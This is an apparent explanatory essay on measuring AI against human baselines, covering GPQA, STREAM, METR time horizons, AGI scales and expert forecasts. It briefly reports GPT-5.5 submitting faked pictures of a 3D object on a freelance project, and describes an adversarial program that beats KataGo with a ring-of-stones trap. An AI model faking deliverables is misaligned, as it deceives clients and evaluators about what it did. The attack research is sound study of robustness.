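Training includes preparation for the test as well as education. In Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), a model's score on a set of science questions rose from 50.4 to 53.3 percent when it was given five worked examples beforehand. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people the same instructions and examples as the AI. Familiarity with a particular job can matter much more. A contractor who has never seen a piece of software may take far longer to repair it than the people who maintain it.

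Pay affects how hard people try. Bored or careless participants lower the baseline, which makes an AI look more dangerous than it is. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which experts earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, plus a bonus of up to $200 for high scores. Fifteen experts working all eight hours would cost $24,000 before bonuses, which helps to explain why researchers often settle for fewer people or a shorter test.

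The last requirement is that people and AI take the same test. Kang and colleagues found that people scored 16 to 21 points lower when questions had their original two to five possible answers instead of only two. The number of attempts can matter even more. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how a version of the company's o1 model took part in that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. Like the human contestants, it had ten hours for six problems and could submit 50 solutions to each. It scored 213 points, in the middle of the field. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

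The 50-submission score is the fair comparison with the contestants. But the other score may be more relevant to some dangers, because an attacker will use whatever conditions suit the AI best. For example, a hacker who can test 10,000 break-in methods on a private copy of a program needs only one to work.

### Human level at any cost, or at human cost

*Human-Level AI* (2014), from the research group AI Impacts, notes that the term can mean either AI that can do what a person does at any cost and speed, or AI that can replace the person, which requires it to be as cheap as the person and usable in the same situations. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, thought the first could plausibly arrive years before the second, although people often imagine them arriving together.

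Suppose a security consultant takes 40 hours to find a way into a company's network and charges $100 an hour, or $4,000 in all. An AI does the job equally well but uses $400,000 worth of computing. It has reached human level at any cost, but it would have to be a hundred times cheaper to reach human level at human cost. No security firm would replace its consultants with it, but a criminal gang that expected a $5 million ransom might pay for it.

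The AI might not stay expensive for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At that rate the job would cost $100,000 after one year, $25,000 after two and $6,250 after three, and it would become cheaper than hiring the consultant during the fourth. Under Anthropic's threshold for replacing its research staff, the AI can cost up to five times as much as the people. Here that limit is $20,000, which the AI would meet during the third year. So with no improvement in the quality of its work, the same system reaches "human level" today if cost is ignored, in a little over two years if it can cost five times as much as the consultant, and in a little over three if it can cost no more than the consultant.

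AI Impacts recommends using "human level at human cost" for questions about the labour market, very fast economic growth and AI research that speeds itself up by legitimate means, because all of these need AI in large numbers. It recommends "human level at any cost" for asking how people will react to such an AI, or whether it might seize resources illegally and cause destruction. A government watching for such a seizure or destruction would react too late if it waited for AI to become cheaper than people.

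Both versions can also mislead because skills develop at different rates. By the time an AI matches people at everything, it will be far ahead of them at many things. Grace gives the example of arithmetic, where any "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people.

### What safety reports should disclose

AI companies test their models for abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and often publish the results when they release a model. These reports often leave out basic details, so McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. For example, STREAM cites earlier work by Wei and others on claims that an AI is above the human average, made without clearly stating how expert the humans were.

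Under STREAM, a company that compares its model with people must report how many people took the test, their qualifications and scores, how long they were given and what resources they could use. To earn full marks, it must also explain how it recruited and motivated them, how long they spent on a typical question, how uncertain the scores are and how their test differed from the AI's. These details must be in the model report itself, even if another organisation tested the people.

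An average from a small group of people can be very uncertain. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, fifteen invented experts average 62 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 51.7 to 72.3. Scores of 55 and 70 percent both fall inside that interval, so a reader couldn't be confident that an AI with the lower score was worse than the experts, or that one with the higher score was better. Small samples have been a frequent problem in human baselines for AI, and Wei and others recommend working out in advance how many people a test needs.

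A company without a human baseline has to explain why. Having people do the task might be illegal or unsafe, or earlier models might already be so far above experts that the comparison is no longer informative. The company must then compare the score with something else. A less advanced developer can show that its model scores below a rival's, but McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on this. If each new model looks acceptable because it is only slightly better than the last, the whole industry can reach a dangerous level without any one comparison revealing it.

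*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three models from spring 2025 against the standard. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but many details were reported inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. The companies could have improved their reports considerably just by adopting one another's best reporting practices.

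### One science test, several dates

GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how much the reference group matters. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search should not be enough to answer them. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts with PhDs scored 65 percent. Skilled people from other fields, who could use the web, scored 34 percent, when guessing would be expected to score 25 percent. According to Anthropic, these non-specialists spent more than 30 minutes on each question.

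When the GPQA test appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 already scored higher than non-specialists. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) puts GPT-4's score at 39 percent and the expert baseline at 70 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached about 50 percent in March 2024. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent and became the first model to beat PhD experts, whom OpenAI had recruited for the comparison. AI therefore reached "human level" on this test by November 2023 if the comparison is with non-specialists, or in September 2024 if it is with experts.

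A third reference group, scientists who each answer all the questions alone, falls between these two. A physicist is a specialist on only about a third of the questions. If the three subjects have equal weight, a scientist who scores 65 percent in their own subject and 34 percent in the other two will average 44 percent. A physicist, a chemist and a biologist who divided the questions by subject would average 65 percent. Claude 3 Opus was therefore probably better at the test than a typical scientist working alone, but worse than a team of three.

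Even the specialists' score is uncertain. Artificial Analysis gives 65 percent, OpenAI gives 70, and Anthropic gives a range of 60 to 80. If 80 percent is right, o1 did not quite match the specialists in 2024. GPT-5.2 scored 92 percent in December 2025, above all of these estimates.

Part of the uncertainty comes from how the GPQA questions were chosen. Companies usually report scores on the 198 "Diamond" questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, expert checkers answered these questions correctly, and no more than one in three non-experts did. Those non-experts can't have averaged more than 33 percent on them, so the widely quoted 34 percent must come from a broader set of questions. The selection also makes the expert checkers look better than a new group of experts would. OpenAI avoided this problem by recruiting its own experts.

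By autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.3 percent, nearly three times the non-specialists' 34 percent. But no model can score twice the specialists' 65 percent, since the maximum is 100. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so close to that maximum. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests, among other things, setting tasks well above expert level. Some would be mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, for which the human baseline is zero. Others would be tasks such as making a computer program run faster, where an AI can exceed the best human result. A threshold for such a task could be set at twice the speed of the best human version, and anyone could check whether an AI's program met it.

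### From fair tests to dangerous abilities

If a company tested fifty well-paid specialists under exactly the same conditions as its AI and published every detail, readers would learn only whether the AI beat those specialists at those questions. Whether the AI had become dangerous would depend on what had been stopping people from causing harm. Beating specialists matters most where scarce expertise is the main barrier, as Anthropic thinks it is for new weapons. If would-be poisoners fail because they can't buy the ingredients or handle them safely, an AI that outscores chemists adds much less danger. OpenAI made a similar point about o1 outscoring the PhDs, saying the result showed only that the model was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

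McCaslin and colleagues treat fairness and danger as separate questions. STREAM grades how well companies report their tests, not how good the tests are or whether the companies draw the right conclusions about risk. But under STREAM, each company should also name the threat that a test relates to and state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability in question. In one invented example, eight biosecurity experts agree that a score of 45 to 65 percent would be moderately concerning and a higher score highly concerning. The experts base these limits on their judgement of what an attacker would need to know, so the limits could be above or below an expert's score.

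An average score also doesn't show which questions the AI gets right. Each model in Kang and colleagues' study correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time, and some of these models missed hundreds that most people got right. A model with a below-human average may therefore already be able to do a particular task that people can't.

Comparing an AI with people also leaves out what the two can do together. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that tests for misuse, such as help with designing biological weapons, are tests of a person and an AI as a team, and that looking at the AI alone "would greatly underestimate the risks". To measure uplift, or how much the AI improves people's performance, researchers have to test beginners with and without it and make the same choices about time, tools, training and pay.

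## Single tasks, whole jobs and general ability

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Eleven days earlier, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent of the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects. Claude had helped solve a problem that defeated mathematicians for 167 years while still failing on most of the freelance projects in the index.

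The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the index from 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

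The best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. Some of that rise probably came from more favorable test conditions. In July, a second AI agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The top model could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models.

The professionals' own work sets the standard, so people score 100 percent by definition. But no freelancer works in all 23 fields. As with Claude 3 Opus and the GPQA science questions, Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore probably better than any one person on the index as a whole, but worse than the relevant specialist on most of its projects.

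AI has trouble with more than freelance work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own office. None of them, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Why AI skills are uneven

People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, so an employer can learn something about an applicant's general ability from a single exam. The same inference is much weaker for AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a machine with a good exam score can't necessarily do what a person with that score could.

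Part of the reason is the data AI learns from. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that models were strongest where they could draw on vast amounts of training data, as in general knowledge, writing and mathematics. They were weakest at storing new long-term memories, an ability that more training data doesn't provide. A model that forgets each conversation has to relearn a client's business each time, however much it knows about business in general.

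Whether AI can do a task depends less on the task's size than one might expect. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so an AI can find out that a step is wrong without asking anybody. No program can reliably tell it whether a client will like an animation. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI reviewers on the Remote Labor Index, the reviewers overestimated the success of one model, GPT-5.5, by a factor of nearly three. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D object, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the object itself. 新智元 reports that projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for AI, although in programming longer tasks are harder for it.

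### Four scores and several verdicts

Describing an AI with uneven skills as "twice human level" requires combining those skills into one number. Suppose testers measure how much acceptable work an AI and a professional each produce in an hour, and find that the AI produces 6 times as much as the professional in programming, twice as much in translation, the same amount in data analysis and a quarter as much in graphic design.

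| How to combine 6, 2, 1 and 0.25 | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.3 | Twice human level |
| Geometric mean (multiply them and take the fourth root) | 1.3 | Slightly above human level |
| Harmonic mean (average the time per unit of work) | 0.7 | Below human level |
| Minimum | 0.25 | A quarter of human level |
| Share of domains at or above 1 | 3 in 4 | Human level at most things |

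All five results are correct, but they apply to different questions. The mean fits a case where the AI spends an hour on each kind of work and somebody adds up the output. The harmonic mean fits a job with fixed parts. If a project has one part for each kind of work, and each part takes a professional an hour, a professional needs four hours. The AI needs 10 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and four hours, or 5 hours 40 minutes in all, so it is slower at the whole job even though it is "twice human" on average. If a person did the graphic design after the AI had finished the rest, the project would take 2 hours 40 minutes.

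The mean also depends on whose performance is the baseline. The professional's scores relative to the AI are 0.17, 0.5, 1 and 4, with a mean of 1.4, so on average the AI is 2.3 times as good as the professional and the professional is 1.4 times as good as the AI. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction, but like the other measures it depends on how the testers divide up the work. If they split graphic design into logos and page layout, and the AI scores 0.25 on both, the geometric mean falls from 1.3 to 0.94, which puts the AI below human level even though the AI hasn't changed.

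The same numbers illustrate Grace's point that an AI with every human skill would be far ahead in many of them. Suppose all four scores double every year. After two years, graphic design reaches human level and the scores are 24, 8, 4 and 1. The AI now matches people at everything for the first time, and its mean score is more than nine times human level. Measured by the mean, it had already passed "twice human level" two years before it reached "human level in every domain", even though the latter may sound like a lower threshold.

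### The Levels of AGI grid

One way to handle uneven skills is to sort AI systems into a grid instead of giving each a single number. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) grades systems by performance (how good they are) and generality (how many kinds of task they are good at). Its examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Standard on each task | Narrow example | General example |
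|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

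The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would leave out people who can't read English. The researchers found this hard to apply consistently. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Most people can't draw well, though, and comparing it with trained illustrators might have lowered its rating.

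To earn a general rating, a system must reach the standard on "most" of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues don't choose the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100 percent. The required share could change a system's rating by two levels. Suppose an AI reaches the 50th percentile on 92 tasks out of 100 and the 90th percentile on 70 of them. It is an Expert AGI if the required share is 70 percent, a Competent AGI if it is 90 percent, and an Emerging AGI if it is 95 percent. Morris told Scientific American that picking the right tasks was still "an active area of research".

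Like the scale based on human rarity, the grid can't show how far an AI is above the best person, so it can't represent "twice the best human". It does loosely link levels to dangers. Morris and colleagues expect mass job losses to become a risk around Expert AGI and the most extreme risks to emerge mainly at the top two levels, while at lower levels they worry more about people misusing AI. They add that the order in which an AI acquires skills matters, since one that mastered chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous. Such an AI might have a low general rating, so whether the danger depends on generality at all is a separate question.

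### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues measure general ability with a single number. They define AGI as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests, and group the abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
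|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

An AI earns no extra points for being better than people. GPT-5 earns one point for reading quickly, one for writing quickly and one for quick arithmetic, and it would earn the same three points if it were a million times faster. With the same cap, the AI in the four-domain example would score 81 percent, because its 6 and its 2 would each count as 1. A capped score is useful for finding what an AI still lacks, but it can't express "twice human level". An AI with full marks in a domain could become far more dangerous there without its score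 rising.

A score of 100 percent is also a higher standard than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it describes someone who has mastered everything tested, which takes more than a college degree. They don't report how graduates would do, so readers can't tell whether 57 percent is far below a typical graduate's score.

The researchers themselves raise the most serious objection, which is to adding the domains together. An AI that scored 90 percent overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, so they recommend publishing the score for every domain. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and argues that a total is misleading because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. He recalculates the scores with other kinds of average. GPT-5 gets 58 percent with the ordinary mean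 (he starts from a slightly higher total than the researchers do), 16 percent with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. He then averages the results across the whole range of means from the ordinary to the harmonic, which gives 24 percent for GPT-5 and 7 percent for GPT-4.

Fourati is right that a missing ability can make the others useless, but his numbers depend heavily on how he handles a score of zero. The true geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero. He gets 16 percent by replacing GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number, and a floor of one percentage point would give about 39 percent. Improving memory storage from 0 to 30 percent would raise the ordinary mean by only 3 points but the true geometric mean from 0 to 54 percent. Fourati also notes that his 24 percent is close to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult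 test of abstract reasoning, but this is weak support because the two percentages are on different scales.

How much a weakness matters depends partly on whether an AI can work around it. Developers compensate for a model's poor memory by giving it a lot of text at the start of each task. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience. But for a task that takes an afternoon, the workaround may be as good as having a better memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that an AI able to engineer a pandemic, or one able to attack a power grid, could arrive before AGI.

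*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, praises the one by Hendrycks and colleagues for naming its reference group precisely, but points out that it doesn't specify whether an AI may wait to be prompted. An employee often has to notice that something needs doing before anybody mentions it, so an AI that passes every test in the ten domains when an examiner sets the questions might still be a poor employee.

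Some psychologists reject the idea of measuring general intelligence. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and that some abilities work against each other. Young children's minds change easily, which makes them learn quickly but plan badly. If Gopnik is right, the total of the ten scores doesn't measure anything that exists in an AI or a person.

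### Go programs that amateurs can beat

Skills can be uneven even within one narrow task. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, and later programs, including KataGo, which anybody can download, became stronger still. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported that a program they had trained to find weaknesses in KataGo won more than 97 percent of its games against it. The program got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to escape. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, used the same method to win 14 games out of 15 without help from a computer.

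The attacking program was otherwise bad at Go. Human amateurs easily beat it, the program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats nearly all amateurs who don't know the trick. An Elo rating gives each player one number, so no set of ratings can represent this cycle. "Superhuman" accurately described KataGo's results against opponents who were trying to play well, but not against those looking for a blind spot.

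In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: a version of KataGo that had practised on examples of the trap, many rounds of training a program and its attacker against each other, and a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood a new attacker trained against it. Many of the new attacks were variations on the same trap. People may therefore be able to defeat an AI that is superhuman on average, but only if they have time to study it first. An AI that guards something valuable could perform excellently in ordinary use and still fail against an intruder who has found its weakness.

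### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Expert forecasts also depend on whether the question is about tasks or jobs. In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people took part, or 15 percent of those contacted.

One group of 1,714 respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could meet this standard for every task by 2047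 and for every occupation by 2116. It gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

To get these dates, the researchers turned each person's answers into a curve of probability rising over time, averaged the curves and found where the average reached 50 percent. Although often described as median dates, the results aren't a typical respondent's answers. If half of the respondents had been certain of 2035 and the other half of 2135, the average would have stayed at 50 percent for the whole century in between.

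A gap of 69 years is hard to justify, because occupations are made of tasks, and machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job better too. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) also report gaps of more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. They say they don't know the cause, but offer several possible explanations. The occupations group was first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may make automation seem harder. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The earlier version adds that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or may slip into predicting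 when employers will actually replace people.

Smaller changes in wording also changed the answers a lot. Respondents asked for the year in which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task gave a date 17 years away on average, while the answers of those asked for probabilities in fixed years implied a date 34 years away. The 2047 date combines both sets of answers.

Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance that, once machines could do every task better than people, AI would become vastly better than people at all professions. The median answer was 10 percent within two years of that point and 60 percent within thirty. Most respondents therefore expected a long gap between AI passing human level and far exceeding it.

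In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts a more exact question, about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI would have to do this on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events, gave the same probability and a date of 2047.

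The question covers whole occupations, but its 2050 date is much closer to the tasks group's 2047 than to 2116. This suggests that physical work accounts for part of the earlier gap between those two dates, though the panel was a different group of people, questioned after two and a half years of rapid progress. The 2050 date also leaves out the 20 percent chance that the event won't happen this century. Including that chance would move the date with even odds to roughly 2057.

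### How the forecasts have fared

Some of these predictions have already failed. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. More than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected it in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so the event came about 24 years earlier than the first forecast and 28 years earlier than the second.

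Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI researchers less so. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd estimates that things they predicted within six months usually arrived in six to eighteen months.

His own forecasts show how large the errors were. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, would be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also gave only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027. This was partly because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and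 having new ideas, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be narrow.

Todd's forecasts for the wider economy were more accurate. Like most forecasters, he had expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Revenue was an exception. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, five months before superforecasters had expected them to reach $90 billion. His evidence that people underestimate AI therefore comes mostly from benchmarks and sales. It doesn't show that the dates forecast for automating whole occupations are too late by a similar margin, because an AI can master the tasks that are easiest to test and still lack something that most jobs require.

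He also chose which forecasts to score, and others have found smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median predictions for that year's benchmark scores were mostly close, though one was 20 points too low. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted much the same scores as people who expected it later, and did about as well, so a year of benchmark results couldn't show which group was right.

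## Experiments that time AI against people

Hours can meaningfully be doubled, unlike IQ points, so time is an attractive basis for comparing AI with people. The best-known experiments come from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR reports each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The AI's own speed doesn't count, although the AI is usually several times faster than a person when it succeeds.

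### From stopwatch to horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The easiest, such as picking out a certain type of file by its name, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program 30 times faster at testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

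The researchers first hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

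Each model then attempted each task about eight times. If a task had a graded score, the model had to reach a target that represented human performance. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve that Epoch AI uses in its index. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the data. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent horizon.

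The formula is simpler when written as the odds of success, which are (h/t)^β. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model's odds are 2 to 1 on a one-hour task (67 percent) and 1 to 2 on a four-hour task (33 percent).

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks, even when their length matches its 50 percent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

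### The same model at other success rates

Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons were four to six times shorter at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR's report on the model, as quoted in the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

Those two figures are enough to fix METR's curve for GPT-5 and extend it to other success rates, but another curve may be right. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an AI agent with a constant risk of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. GPT-5's success rate would then halve with every additional 2 hours 17 minutes of task length.

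| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon on METR's curve | With a constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 10% | 34 hours | 7 hours 36 minutes |

The top and bottom rows are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish horizons for those rates. In a METR note on the method's limits (2026), one of the lead authors explains that a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of mistakes. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99 percent horizon of zero.

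The right success rate depends on the danger. A company that let an AI run its safety checks unsupervised might need it to succeed 99 times in 100. A hacker who can retry without being noticed might need only one success in ten, though retrying wouldn't help with tasks the model always fails. The same model could therefore have already passed a threshold of "one day's work" at the hacker's success rate while still being far below it at the company's.

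### From one hour to 27

METR has measured models going back to GPT-2, which was released in 2019 and had a time horizon of two seconds. The later figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks; Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026); and METR's running list of results.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
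|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

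In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The original paper found that they doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth since 2024.

The acceleration brings forecasts forward. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend of doubling every seven months and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon that started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months would reach that length around September 2027. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

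Some changes in the numbers come from changes in how METR measures them. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, though neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. Soon afterwards METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, so the January figures in the table are a little high for the newest models.

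### What it costs to time a long task

People fail at long tasks too. In the original study, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks. If METR paid four people $100 an hour to try a 16-hour task, it would spend $6,400 and probably get two usable times. Thirty such tasks would cost $192,000. Many professionals also can't spare two working days for a test.

METR had therefore timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks, those that should take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper approach that uses AI models' performance to predict how long people would take, but the human baseline would then depend partly on the AI systems being compared with it.

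The intervals also widen because the tasks are becoming too easy for the models. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. Once it completes nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a handful of failures. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom, so testers can't tell from the data whether the model can do most of a day's work or more than a week's.

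### Contractors and maintainers

Even a well-measured horizon depends on whom METR timed. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real repairs to METR's own software. Contractors who had never seen the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The AI models did about as well as their horizons predicted when a repair's length was measured by the contractors' time, and worse than predicted when it was measured by the maintainers' time.

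Suppose a company sets a threshold at an AI that can do eight hours of a programmer's work. If the programmer is a contractor, a model with a 27-hour horizon is well past it. If the programmer is a maintainer, the same model falls short, because work that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor between 40 and 144. At one doubling every 3.6 months, using maintainers instead of contractors as the baseline delays reaching the threshold by 8 to 15 months. The true delay may be shorter, because newcomers spend part of their extra time learning the code, and that learning time matters less in a long project.

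METR uses contractors because the AI systems it tests also start without any background, and it advises readers to think of a new hire or a freelancer. Contractors are a sensible baseline for an outside hacker, who usually knows no more about a company's code than a contractor does, but they are too easy a baseline for deciding whether AI could replace a laboratory's own researchers, who have worked with the same code for years.

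ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. METR also ignores failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, although somebody who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Including these failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

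### RE-Bench: who was ahead depended on the clock

An earlier METR experiment, RE-Bench, held the tasks fixed and varied the time. Published in 2024, it has seven machine-learning research problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and METR compared their scores with those of the best AI models at the time.

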